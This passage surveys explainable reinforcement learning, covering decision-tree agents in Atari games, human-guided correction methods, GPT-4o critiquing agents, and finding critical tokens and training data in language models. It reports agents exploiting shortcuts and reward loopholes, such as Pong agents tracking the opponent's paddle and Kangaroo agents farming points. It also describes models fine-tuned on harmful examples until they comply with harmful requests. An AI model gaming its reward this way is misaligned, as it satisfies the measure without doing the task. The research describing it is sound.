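The program first lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. A fixed set of functions then calculates quantities such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one. An action selector uses these numbers to choose a move. Delfosse and colleagues used PPO to train a small neural network as the selector, then used VIPER to convert it into a decision tree.

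The tree plays the game, so a SCoBot is a readable policy and not a post-hoc explanation of another agent. In eight of nine Atari games, SCoBots adjusted by the researchers scored about as well as, or better than, an ordinary image-based PPO agent. However, the SCoBots had the advantage of getting the objects' positions from the console's memory instead of having to find them in the image.

### The shortcut in Pong

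The Pong agent's tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the built-in opponent follows the ball with a short delay. In a sample of random play, the vertical positions of the opponent and the ball had a correlation of 0.996. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be a more reliable signal.

Delfosse and colleagues tested whether image-based agents had the same fault by making the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The SCoBot and the image-based agents all fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps had not revealed the fault, since they marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player. Inspecting the readable agent had therefore suggested a fault in the unreadable ones, which the altered game confirmed.

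An agent might also fail because a screen without an opponent looks unfamiliar. To address this, another version of the game keeps the opponent visible but freezes it while the ball flies towards the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) that changing the opponent's behaviour also lowers agents' scores.

Delfosse and colleagues call the problem previously unknown, but *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already suggested it. That work compared agents trained against two hand-written opponents, one that always tracked the ball and one that moved at random whenever the ball was moving away from it. Agents trained against the first seemed to find a better policy, but probably by using the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position. The tree made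 the shortcut easy to see, but a developer could have suspected it without any explanation of the network.

### What the repair achieved

Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent without it. The table gives average scores. The maximum is 21, and a random player gets −20.7.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Image-based PPO agent | 16.4 ± 1.5 | About random |
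| SCoBot before the repair | 17.2 ± 1.9 | About random |
| SCoBot after the repair | 17.5 ± 1.8 | Still plays successfully |

The score in ordinary Pong rose by only 0.3, far less than the standard deviations. The benefit appears when the game changes, but the test with the invisible opponent gives the repaired agent a large built-in advantage. That agent never receives the opponent's position, so hiding the opponent doesn't change its input. The result does show that an agent can play Pong well without information about its opponent's position.

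A post-hoc explainer might have revealed the shortcut in an image-based agent, but the network's input has no separate entry for the opponent that a developer could delete. The developer would have to paint over the opponent's paddle in every frame and retrain the agent. The SCoBot also needed retraining, which took about six hours, but the change to its input was trivial.

Delfosse and colleagues also tried leaving the opponent in view and adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. They observed that agents trained this way didn't rely on the opponent either. A beginner hit a winning shot about every 820 steps, instead of every 2,230, so the extra reward made early learning easier.

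Blüml and colleagues later tested many kinds of agent on simplified versions of 17 Atari games. SCoBots' performance dropped the least, by 20 per cent overall. The researchers also had 128 people each play one of 15 games and then an altered version of it, and they adapted far better than the agents. This supports the idea that people have knowledge worth passing on, although the study did not involve explanations.

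### Marking what matters on the screen

Deleting the opponent corrected a cause of the agent's behaviour in one step. In other methods, people make many small judgements while the agent trains. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, EXPAND. A person watches replays, labels actions as good or bad, and marks the objects that matter for the decision. In the driving game Enduro, a detector outlines the cars and lanes, so the person only has to deselect the irrelevant ones.

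Each label adds a penalty to the usual DQN loss. If the person calls action a good, the penalty is

max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

This is the same quantity as UTILITY's misleading level. UTILITY discourages an action with a high level, whereas EXPAND assumes the person is right and the Q-values are wrong. If the person calls the agent's preferred action bad, the penalty is that action's Q-value minus the second-best Q-value, plus a margin.

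Suppose the Q-values for left, straight and right are 4, 5 and 3, and the margin is 0.5. If a person labels "right" as good, the penalty is 5 − 3 = 2. If they label "straight" as bad, the penalty is 5 − 4 + 0.5 = 1.5, and it drops to zero once another action has the highest Q-value.

The program makes several copies of the frame and blurs everything in them except the marked objects. It applies the good-or-bad penalty to these copies too, and adds a smaller penalty whenever the Q-values for a copy differ from those for the original frame. SGQN's masking penalty works similarly, but its mask comes from the critic's own gradients. If a critic relies on the wrong object, its own mask will probably keep that object, while a person can leave it out.

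Most of the experiments used a simulated trainer, built from an already trained agent and hand-written rules for marking objects. In Pong and a simple taxi game, EXPAND needed about 35 per cent less practice to reach a near-optimal policy than methods that used only labels. In Montezuma's Revenge it was no better than labels alone.

Guan and colleagues then tested EXPAND with human trainers in Enduro, with at most 30 minutes of interaction per run. The trainers gave an average of 2,026 labels when they also marked objects, and 2,405 when they didn't. EXPAND clearly outperformed training with labels alone despite using fewer labels, though each method had only three runs.

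Blurring or cropping frames without regard to the marked objects didn't help, so the benefit of the marks came from knowing which parts to preserve. Another method trained the agent to make its saliency map match the marks, but it failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five tasks. Guan and colleagues suspect that matching the marks conflicted with earning rewards.

EXPAND's trainers explain their judgements to the agent but get no explanation of its behaviour. This matters in Pong, where the simulated trainer marked the ball and both paddles as relevant. Although reasonable-looking, those marks leave the opponent's paddle unblurred in every copy, so the agent could keep using the shortcut. A human trainer who had not seen the decision tree would probably have marked the same three objects.

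### Supplying a better action

*Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces ICoPro, a method that uses more specific feedback. A person watches a short clip of the agent, 25 steps long in Atari games, and either approves the whole clip or picks a moment and chooses a better action. The agent learns from these corrections and from a reward that may be only roughly right.

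The loss for a correction a* in state s is

L = max [Q(s, a) + C(a)] − Q(s, a*)

where the maximum is over all actions, and C(a) is 0 for the corrected action and 0.05 for every other one. Suppose the Q-values in Pong are 0.30 for up and 0.32 for down, and the person chooses up. Adding the margin to down gives 0.37, so the loss is 0.37 − 0.30 = 0.07. It reaches zero once up is worth at least 0.05 more than down.

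Training alternates between two phases. The network first learns from the corrections until its choices match 98 per cent of them. It then learns from the reward, while the loss from the first phase keeps its choices close to the corrections. In this second phase, ICoPro also treats the network's earlier choices as corrections in unlabelled states, which stabilises training and reduces the number of human labels needed.

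Jiang and colleagues mostly used previously trained agents as simulated labellers, and labelled at most 1 per cent of the steps. In Boxing, an agent that learned from the reward alone scored 2.0. With 2,000 corrections, the better of two methods that learned only from corrections scored 25.0, and ICoPro scored 61.5, close to the labeller's 66.1. In Seaquest, ICoPro scored 1,275, above its labeller's 1,072. It also performed well when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random.

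They also collected 500 corrections from people for Pong and for a simulated car on a highway. The Pong agent scored 7.83, compared with −11.26 for an agent that only imitated the corrections. The car drove at nearly its top speed and overtook other cars, which it never learned to do from a reward that only penalised crashes. It crashed in 22 per cent of its runs, which is still poor, though better than the 41 per cent for imitation alone.

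ICoPro's labellers, like EXPAND's trainers, see what the agent does but not why. If a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle and still reaches every ball, its clips contain no obvious mistake to correct.

### Rules from people without robotics training

van Waveren, Pek and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me If I'm Wrong*, studied how well ordinary people can diagnose and repair a failure. They recruited 28 people online, most of whom had little or no programming experience, and showed each of them three failures of a simulated kitchen robot. In one, the robot tries to fetch a tomato slice, but the kitchen has only whole tomatoes. Participants saw a picture of the kitchen and a list of the robot's actions up to the failure. They then wrote down why it had failed and what rule would prevent this in future.

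On average, 77 per cent of the diagnoses and about two-thirds of the rules were correct. Participants earned seven dollars for the session, which took 28 minutes. Many struggled when they had to build the same rules from visual programming blocks.

The researchers turned some of the rules into shields, which are filters that replace or forbid certain actions. They then retrained the robot with the shield in place, without adding any of the rules to a training loss. With a correct rule for the tomato, the robot learned about 30 per cent faster than without one. When it had run out of wheat flour for a cake, it learned the task in 104 episodes on average with a rule to use almond flour, but had not learned it reliably after 500 episodes without the rule. The robot used a table of Q-values rather than a neural network, so these gains may not carry over to deep agents.

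The four methods differ in what people see before they make a correction.

| Method | What the person sees | What the person supplies | Reported human effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBots | The agent's decision tree | An object to remove or an extra reward | None reported |
| EXPAND | Replays | Good-or-bad labels and relevant objects | 30 minutes, about 2,000 labels |
| ICoPro | Short clips | Better actions | 500 corrections |
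| Shields | The failed actions and the kitchen | A rule in words | 28 minutes for three failures |

Only the SCoBots show people how the agent makes its decisions. The kitchen robot's list of actions comes closer to an explanation than a plain replay does, because it names the action that failed, but it doesn't show why the policy chose that action.

### Do explanations help people make better decisions?

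Delfosse and colleagues read the decision trees themselves and knew both the game and the model well, so their success doesn't show that other people could do the same. Ratings, such as the participants' preference for StateMask's explanations, don't show this either, since people may like an explanation that doesn't help them.

The studies that measured performance give only weak evidence that explanations help. Saliency maps seemed to help students judge Breakout agents, but practice may explain part of the gain. Only one more participant recognised the better-trained runner with EDGE than with saliency maps.

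The largest advantage in helping players predict an agent's actions was that of CausalXRL's graphs over SHAP values. But with only eight predictions per method, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time, even if the predictions were independent. The evidence for HIGHLIGHTS is stronger, because its summaries helped a larger group choose the better agent.

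None of the participants in these studies were asked to repair an agent. Van Waveren and colleagues did ask for repairs, but they showed everyone the same kind of information, so their results don't show how much that information helped. To test directly whether explanations help, researchers could give two groups the same faulty agent, one with an explanation and the other with recordings only. They would then apply each group's corrections and compare the agents in the original game and in altered versions. They should also measure how long each group took, because reading an explanation leaves less time for labelling.

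Recent software makes such tests easier to run. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) introduced a library of methods for generating counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar situation where the agent would have acted differently. They cite earlier controlled studies in which such explanations improved people's understanding and supported their decisions. But they evaluated their own library only with automatic measures, using an agent that moves bicycles between hire stations. The methods found an explanation for 99 per cent of the selected decisions. Three of the four methods averaged between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation, which would be slow for someone checking many decisions.

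### What people know and what they get wrong

The best argument for human correction is that the reward may be wrong. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys for points. The SCoBot did this too, and its average score of 2,777 was close to the human score of 3,035. A method designed only to raise the return is not designed to correct this behaviour. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the joey, and the new agent completed the level.

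People can also choose the wrong correction. In Skiing, the SCoBot scored worse than a random player, so Delfosse and colleagues added a reward based on its distance from the next pair of flags. The agent learned to stop between the flags. After they also rewarded speed, its score improved from −23,004 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player. In Boxing, their adjustments lowered the score from 97.1 to 69.0. They had removed the boxers' previous positions from the input, which may have hidden how the opponent was moving.

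Removing the opponent from Pong also took much less work, since it required one decision, while EXPAND used about 2,000 labels for a single game. If an explanation reveals the general cause of a mistake, one correction can apply to every state. This could be the main practical benefit of showing people an explanation, but Delfosse and colleagues don't report how long they spent reading trees before they found the shortcut. Pong also has only three moving objects, and a tree for a robot with dozens of joints would take much longer to read.

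But a general correction can do more damage than a bad label. Van Waveren and colleagues built shields from some of the incorrect rules. For the tomato and the flour, the shield repeated the action that had just failed, and the robot got stuck in an endless loop. They also tested whether a program could tell correct rules from incorrect ones by their wording, since correct rules tend to resemble one another. The program accepted 52 of the 55 correct rules and 11 of the 29 incorrect ones.

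Checking the return after retraining doesn't catch every bad rule either. In one task, the robot had to deliver coffee without getting stuck on a carpet. One participant suggested a fixed detour of one tile down, one right and one up. The robot learned faster and earned a higher reward with this rule than with the correct one, which was to avoid carpets. But the detour worked only in that kitchen. Van Waveren and colleagues suggest testing each rule in several layouts before the robot adopts it.

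## Language models as explainers and as the agents explained

Correcting an agent by hand takes a lot of time, so Tan and colleagues give the task to a language model, a neural network that generates text. In their method ULTRA, from May 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o reads an agent's recorded episodes, identifies the critical states and suggests better actions or rewards. ULTRA doesn't need to train a mask, because GPT-4o can already reason about many games. But this ability also makes it hard to tell whether its output explains the agent or just describes good play.

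Language models can also be the agents that need explaining, since developers now train them with reinforcement learning too.

### How ULTRA turns an episode into advice

ULTRA first converts the episode into text. In Pong, a program describes the screen as an 80 × 80 grid and gives the positions of the ball and rackets as coordinates. For example, {52, 59, 70, 71} means that a racket covers columns 52 to 59 and rows 70 to 71. For the robot Hopper, the prompt names each of the 11 numbers in the state, such as the height of the torso and the angle of the knee, and the three torques that make up an action. The prompt also contains the rules, the agent's goal and instructions for reasoning about each step.

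The method then has four steps:

1. GPT-4o labels every time step as critical or not and gives a reason. If the agent acted badly at a critical step, GPT-4o proposes another action.
2. A program stores the proposed actions in a look-up table.
3. GPT-4o writes an analysis of what the agent did well and badly. In one Pong episode, it noted that the racket was too far to the left at step 150 to reach the ball.
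4. The agent resumes training with PPO. When it reaches a state in the table, it takes the proposed action, and GPT-4o rates the action from −1 to 1.

The agent's reward in a critical state is

r = r_env + α · r_LLM

where r_env is the game's own reward, r_LLM is GPT-4o's rating, and α is 0.5 in Pong and 0.1 for the robots. If the game gives no reward and GPT-4o rates an action at −0.8, the Pong agent receives −0.4.

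ULTRA's look-up table guides further training of the network, unlike EDGE's. The table is probably less useful for the robots, whose states almost never repeat exactly.

Tan and colleagues tested the proposed actions and the ratings separately and together. The table shows average returns.

| Method | Pong | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO agent | 0.3 | 3,572 | 3,640 | 5,865 |
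| RICE | 0.3 | 3,756 | 3,722 | 5,932 |
| Learned extra reward | 0.35 | 3,779 | 3,730 | 5,975 |
| Reward designed by people | 0.3 | – | – | 5,912 |
| ULTRA, actions only | 0.4 | 3,842 | 3,804 | 6,024 |
| ULTRA, ratings only | 0.5 | 3,891 | 3,957 | 6,102 |
| ULTRA, both | 0.8 | 3,987 | 4,206 | 6,250 |

The full method improved the robots' performance by 7 to 16 per cent, and its lead over RICE was much larger than the standard deviations in all four tasks. If each Pong episode is a single rally worth 1 or −1, as seems likely from the scores, the agent went from winning about 65 per cent of rallies to about 90 per cent.

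### Does GPT-4o explain the agent or know the game?

GPT-4o receives the agent's actions but not its weights, action probabilities or Q-values. Much of its output is advice that would suit any player in the same position. Tan and colleagues put part of the answer in the Pong prompt by telling GPT-4o that steps are not critical while the ball is flying towards the opponent. StateMask had to learn this from the agent's returns.

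GPT-4o doesn't always apply this rule. In one published example, the ball was flying away and the agent moved its racket from columns 12–19 to columns 10–17, further from the ball. GPT-4o wrote that the agent didn't need to catch the ball yet, but rated the move −0.8 because it would make the next return harder. Under the rule in the prompt, GPT-4o should not have rated this step, though the rating may be good coaching.

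Some of the output does concern the particular agent, since GPT-4o analyzes states from that agent's episodes and describes its errors, such as moving too late. To test how much this matters, researchers could give GPT-4o a different agent's episodes and use the advice to train the original agent. For example, one Pong agent might miss balls near the left wall while another reacts too slowly everywhere. If advice based on the second agent's episodes helps the first agent as much as advice based on its own, the gain comes from general knowledge of Pong. If it helps much less, part of the gain comes from information specific to the first agent.

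Tan and colleagues ran neither this control nor a counterpart to RICE's run with random states. They did replace parts of ULTRA one at a time, using the version with ratings only. When StateMask chose the critical states and GPT-4o still rated the actions, the return in Hopper fell from 3,891 to 3,802. When GPT-4o still chose the states but a novelty bonus like RICE's replaced the ratings, the return was 3,789, only 33 points above RICE. The standard deviation of each result is about 70. GPT-4o's choice of states may therefore help a little, but the ratings seem to matter at least as much. Tan and colleagues list an assessment of fidelity among their contributions but report no fidelity scores.

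A developer who only wants a better agent may not care where the advice comes from, but GPT-4o's advice will be less reliable in games it has little information about. A good result in Pong is weak evidence that GPT-4o can diagnose an unfamiliar agent.

### A written answer as an episode

When a language model is the agent, an episode is usually one answer to a question. The state is the question plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The environment adds that token to the text. For maths questions, a program typically gives a reward of 1 at the end if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Without discounting, the return is that final reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes mainly from a second model trained on people's judgements.

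A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), writes several answers to the same question and calculates an advantage for each:

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the key step of a proof or a comma. Searching for critical steps is attractive because it could direct training towards the tokens that decided the result.

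Resetting a language model to an earlier point in its answer is very easy. A robot's simulator has to restore every position and speed, but a program can copy the first 300 tokens of an answer and let the model continue from there any number of times. Resetting is harder when the model also edits files or uses websites, because the program has to restore those too.

Critical steps are harder to define for a language model than for an agent playing a game. StateMask tests a step by replacing its action with a random one, but a random token from the whole vocabulary would turn almost any sentence into nonsense, so nearly every step could look critical. Other replacements, such as "so" for "thus", change the action but not the argument. A model can also correct a mistake hundreds of tokens later, so a serious error may have no effect on the result.

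### Which training examples shaped the model?

The survey by Cheng and colleagues describes three ways to look for important training data instead of important steps. Data Shapley values average an example's contribution over all possible subsets of the training data. Researchers have to approximate this average because even 100 examples have about 10³⁰ subsets. Data masking hides selected tokens and measures how the model's performance changes. Influence functions estimate, without retraining, how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more.

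The influence of training example k on a test example is

I = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(k)

L is the loss, which measures the model's error on an example. Its gradient, ∇L, shows how the loss responds to a small change in each weight, and the Hessian, H, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. For a model with a single weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and a Hessian of 4 give −2 × 3 / 4 = −1.5. The negative sign means that counting the training example more heavily during training would reduce the error on the test example.

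A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, so nobody can calculate it exactly. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) introduced approximations for models with up to 52 billion weights, up from a previous record of 300 million.

The results are not always accurate. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with 7 billion weights on a mixture of harmless and harmful examples, and checked whether influence functions traced harmful answers back to the harmful examples. When half of the examples were harmful, three versions of the method were right 82.5 to 95 per cent of the time. When only 8 per cent were harmful, accuracy fell to between 0.1 and 21.2 per cent, and for one of the models it was no better than guessing. A simpler method, which compares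 the model's internal activity on pairs of examples, was right at least 96 per cent of the time.

Li and colleagues give three reasons for these failures, which the survey also repeats:

- Approximating the Hessian causes errors. To make it invertible, researchers add a small number λ along its diagonal. Li and colleagues argue that the inverse then becomes almost the same as 1/λ in every direction, so the expensive calculation adds little to a simple comparison of gradients. One Hessian-based method did give nearly the same results as a method without a Hessian. But their mathematical argument is incomplete, because the few directions in which the Hessian still matters may be the important ones.
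- The formula assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which is hard to verify for a large model. The accuracy of influence functions varied erratically during fine-tuning, while the simpler method remained accurate.
- A change in the weights may not reflect a change in behaviour. Harmless examples moved one model's weights by a distance of 0.13 and hardly affected its safety. Harmful examples moved them by the same distance and made it comply with about 90 per cent more of the harmful requests. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the influence formula also takes into account the direction in which the weights move.

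These tests used supervised fine-tuning, in which the training data stay fixed. In reinforcement learning, each example also affects what data the model produces later. *A Snapshot of Influence* avoids this problem by considering only one round of training at a time. The method compares the direction in which each record pushes the policy with the direction that should raise the return. It removes records that push the wrong way, trains on the rest and collects new data.

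On ordinary reinforcement learning tasks, this filtering reduced the number of training rounds needed to match standard PPO by 20 to 67 per cent. Removing a similar share of records at random made training worse than removing none, so the choice of records mattered. The researchers also used the method to make GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, produce less toxic text. In that case, each record was a prompt with a complete answer, and the method removed about half of the data and cut the total running time to about a quarter.

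However, a record's effect in a single round can be misleading. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) found records from a simulated moon lander that seemed harmful in the current round but helped later. Their method follows a record's effect through several rounds. To test the method, they removed groups of records, retrained the agent and compared the actual effect with the predicted one. The correlation was 0.19 for the robot Ant and 0.22 for HalfCheetah, versus 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later rounds.

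Those correlations are still low, but filtering with the new method reduced the number of episodes needed to match standard PPO by 42.8 per cent on average over six tasks. Explanations of individual records can apparently be quite inaccurate and still help when a program uses them to remove many records at once. The time saving was smaller because the method trains on each batch twice. In Ant, the method took slightly longer than standard PPO to reach the same performance.

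Liu and colleagues also repeated the toxicity experiment with GPT-Neo. Their method was more than three times as fast as standard training and more than twice as fast as the single-round filter. This suggests the single-round filter was about one and a half times as fast as standard training, well below the fourfold gain in the original experiment. The two experiments used different versions of PPO, which may explain the difference. GPT-Neo dates from 2021, so neither result shows how well filtering works on a recent model.

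### Finding the tokens that decide an answer

The most direct way to find critical tokens relies on how easily a language model can be reset to any point in its answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts with a correct answer, replaces one token with each of the next most probable ones, and has the model finish every version. A token is critical if all the alternatives lead to a wrong result. This is similar to StateMask's test but uses plausible actions instead of random ones. It takes a lot of compute, because testing four alternatives for every token of a 1,000-token answer requires 4,000 continuations.

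Most methods use cheaper signals. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) lists several, including the size of a token's gradient and its entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the possible tokens. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, and 0.06 if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01.

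In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) calculated the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. More than half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth were above 0.672. Words such as "however", "thus" and "suppose" tended to have high entropy, while word endings and parts of formulas had low entropy. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain, high-entropy tokens "forks" because the argument can continue in different directions from there.

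But uncertainty isn't the same as importance. A model may give "thus" and "so" equal probability even though the choice makes no difference. It may also be almost certain that "7 × 8 =" continues with "56", where any other number could ruin the answer.

Wang and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with a variant of GRPO. One version of each model learned from all tokens, and another learned only from the 20 per cent with the highest entropy in each batch. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem.

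| Model | AIME 2024, all tokens | AIME 2024, top 20% | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 34.6 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 | 50.4 | 38.1 | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 | 63.5 | 45.6 | 56.7 |

The largest model gained the most, improving its average over six maths benchmarks by 4.1 points, compared with 0.5 for the smallest. The models that learned only from forks also wrote longer answers. On AIME 2024, the average length of the largest model's answers rose from about 9,600 tokens to 12,200, which may account for part of its improvement.

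When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on the 80 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy, it did much worse. This shows that the forks, the other 20 per cent of tokens, are useful for learning. But the table doesn't show whether choosing them is better than choosing 20 per cent of the tokens at random, which would be the equivalent of RICE's control.

That control matters because leaving out many tokens can be harmless even when no explanation is used to choose them. *Not all tokens are needed(NAT)* (2026) cut off answers at random points and trained only on the beginnings, with a correction to keep the learning signal the same on average. This matched ordinary GRPO with up to half as much gradient calculation, in experiments that included Qwen3-8B. The near-tie for Qwen3-8B in the table is therefore weak evidence for entropy. The gains of the two larger models are more promising.

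*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) compared the most probable token at each position in a text for models before and after reinforcement learning. The top tokens differed at only 1 to 4 per cent of positions, where the original model's entropy was about 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. The trained model's top token was nearly always among the original model's five most probable.

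They then let the original model write answers but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two disagreed. Accuracy on a maths benchmark exactly matched the trained model's. This is expected, because both models always chose their most probable token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's text. As a control, they instead inserted a random choice from the original model's 20 most probable tokens, and accuracy was no better than the original model's. This shows that it matters which token is inserted, but it doesn't test whether it matters where.

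A more informative experiment used only the original model's entropy to choose the positions. The trained model supplied the token wherever entropy exceeded 1.2, which accounted for 1.2 to 8.3 per cent of tokens. The combination matched the trained model in one of four pairs, came close in another and clearly improved on the original model in the other two. Akgül and colleagues turned this into a training method that learns only at high-entropy positions, from a few hundred answers by the original model. They report that it matches or exceeds full reinforcement learning on six maths benchmarks at roughly a thousandth of the cost.

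Attention can also help locate important tokens. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention each token receives from later ones. In 70 maths problems, they replaced tokens with other probable choices and let the model continue. Replacing a high-attention token changed the text more than replacing a low-attention one in 87 per cent of trials. They then gave high-attention tokens more credit during reinforcement learning and report consistent gains. However, the replacement test only measures a token's effect on the wording, and a completely reworded answer can still be correct.

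Ordinary training may already do some of this selection. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) proposes that tokens common to correct and wrong answers receive opposite updates that largely cancel out, while tokens more specific to correct answers keep a stronger signal. This cancellation can't happen within a question if the model writes only one answer to it, as in *FlashREINFORCE* (2026). That method therefore has an optional filter that keeps every token of a successful answer but only the highest-entropy tokens of a failed one, such as the top 20 per cent.

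A signal such as entropy can become less faithful if training rewards the signal itself. Developers of other agents often add a bonus for entropy, as SAC does. Wang and colleagues argue that in a language model this bonus also raises the entropy of tokens that merely complete a word or formula. High entropy would then be a less reliable sign of a fork. Their evidence is indirect, because they trained without the bonus and instead varied the randomness of a trained model's choices. More randomness at the forks improved its AIME scores, while more randomness elsewhere could produce nonsense. The signal was fairly stable without the bonus. After 1,360 training steps, about 87 per cent of the positions with the highest entropy were the same as for the original model. Using entropy to choose which tokens to train on is therefore probably safer than rewarding the model for higher entropy.

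## Games with several agents, layered tasks and curricula: three proposed uses

Nearly all the game-playing agents and robots described so far learned a single task, alone or against an opponent that didn't change. The survey by Cheng and colleagues ends with three suggestions for more complicated settings, each made in one sentence and without an experiment. Explanations could help find equilibrium strategies in games. They could clarify the switch from one subtask to the next in hierarchical learning, which divides a long task into subtasks. They could also help developers choose where an agent starts in curriculum learning, which orders the agent's practice.

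### Why critical states depend on the opponent

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, a simple example, the agent and its opponent choose heads or tails at the same time. The agent wins a point from its opponent if the choices match and loses one if they differ.

| Agent's points | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
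|---|---|---|
| Agent plays heads | +1 | −1 |
| Agent plays tails | −1 | +1 |

The game's only equilibrium is for both players to toss a fair coin. Each then expects 0 points, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If the agent instead plays heads 70 per cent of the time, an opponent that always plays tails wins an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per round from it.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium, where it is 0. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) defines it as the average amount the two players could gain by switching to their best replies. If the agent plays heads 70 per cent of the time and its opponent tosses a fair coin, the agent can gain nothing by switching and the opponent can gain 0.4, so the exploitability is 0.2.

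Methods such as StateMask classify a state as critical if random actions there change the return. Suppose an agent playing matching pennies wins a point when the coins match and loses one when they don't. If it always plays heads against an opponent that plays heads 90 per cent of the time, it earns an average of 0.8 points per round. Random choices would earn 0, so the decision is critical. Against an opponent that tosses a fair coin, the agent averages 0 whatever it does, so the decision looks unimportant. *Global Behavior of Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Games with Memory Asymmetry* (2024) states the general rule that, in this game, both players' payoffs are fixed if either uses an equilibrium strategy.

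The second result could mislead a developer. An agent that always plays heads loses every round once its opponent notices, so the "unimportant" decision is the agent's worst weakness. Some states matter against any competent opponent, such as a Connect 4 position where the other player has three in a row. But a random-action test against one opponent doesn't distinguish these states from those that matter only against that opponent.

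Cheng and colleagues designed StateMask to explain each agent individually while the other players keep their policies, and their Pong opponent follows fixed rules. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes that fixing one player's policy in a two-player game turns it into an ordinary single-agent problem. The mask therefore finds only the critical states of that problem. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, for example, the moments when the blocker fell over were decisive because that particular blocker had learned to distract the runner.

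Researchers can already look for equilibria without explanations. The 2026 work *Reinforcement Learning* and the 2024 overview both describe Nash-DQN-Exploiter, which trains a second agent to exploit the main agent's weaknesses while the main agent learns. An explanation could identify the states where the exploiter gains most, so that the main agent can practise there. To test this, researchers could let one agent practise from those states and another from random ones, then train a new exploiter against each and compare how much the exploiters win. None of the explanation studies described here has measured exploitability.

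### Explanations for teams

The survey also suggests that explanations could support robust interaction between several agents, and there are some results in this area. In *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced EMAI, which estimates how much each member of a team matters at each step. It trains one mask per agent, as StateMask would, but trains all the masks together. This helps when agents can cover for each other. If either of two defenders could stop an attack alone, randomising one defender's actions does no harm, so testing them separately may lead to both being rated unimportant. Training the masks together can reveal that at least one defender's actions must not be randomised.

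Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven team tasks in StarCraft, simulated football and a simple navigation world. To measure fidelity, they randomised the actions of the agent an explainer rated most important at each step, and compared the effect with doing the same to an agent picked at random. EMAI scored highest in every task. In the largest task, with 27 units against 30, the other explainers did about as well as a random choice or worse.

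They then repaired the teams with a look-up table like EDGE's, but filled it from high-reward episodes and applied it only to the most important agent at each step. In a football counter-attack, this raised the team's reward by 1.44, compared with 0.07 for the best other explainer. But in three tasks another explainer achieved 77 to 84 per cent of EMAI's gain, and in two the gain was smaller than its standard deviation. Chen and colleagues used randomly chosen agents as a baseline for fidelity but not for the repairs. The StarCraft and football teams played against built-in opponents, so a higher reward doesn't mean a team is harder to exploit.

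### MAGIC-MASK

In *MAGIC-MASK* (Maliha and Hougen, 2025), agents share what their masks find. Each agent's policy and mask train at the same time, so the explanation is not post hoc. An agent follows its policy when the mask's output is above 0.5 and acts at random otherwise. Every 50 steps, the program sends the agents a list of important states that the group has found. The agents then avoid random tests in similar states and explore elsewhere. They also take extra random actions, which become rarer as training goes on.

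The idea is that one agent can benefit from another's experience. In an example from the paper, a simulated car that has never encountered a pedestrian learns from another car's accident that braking for pedestrians matters.

However, the description of the method is inconsistent. In the main text, agents share the states where the mask made them act at random, which should be the unimportant ones, but in the appendix they share states with a high mask value. The main formula for training the mask only pushes its average output towards 0.5, so a mask that outputs 0.5 everywhere would satisfy it perfectly without explaining anything. The full objective adds the agent's return and a fidelity term, for which Maliha and Hougen give no formula.

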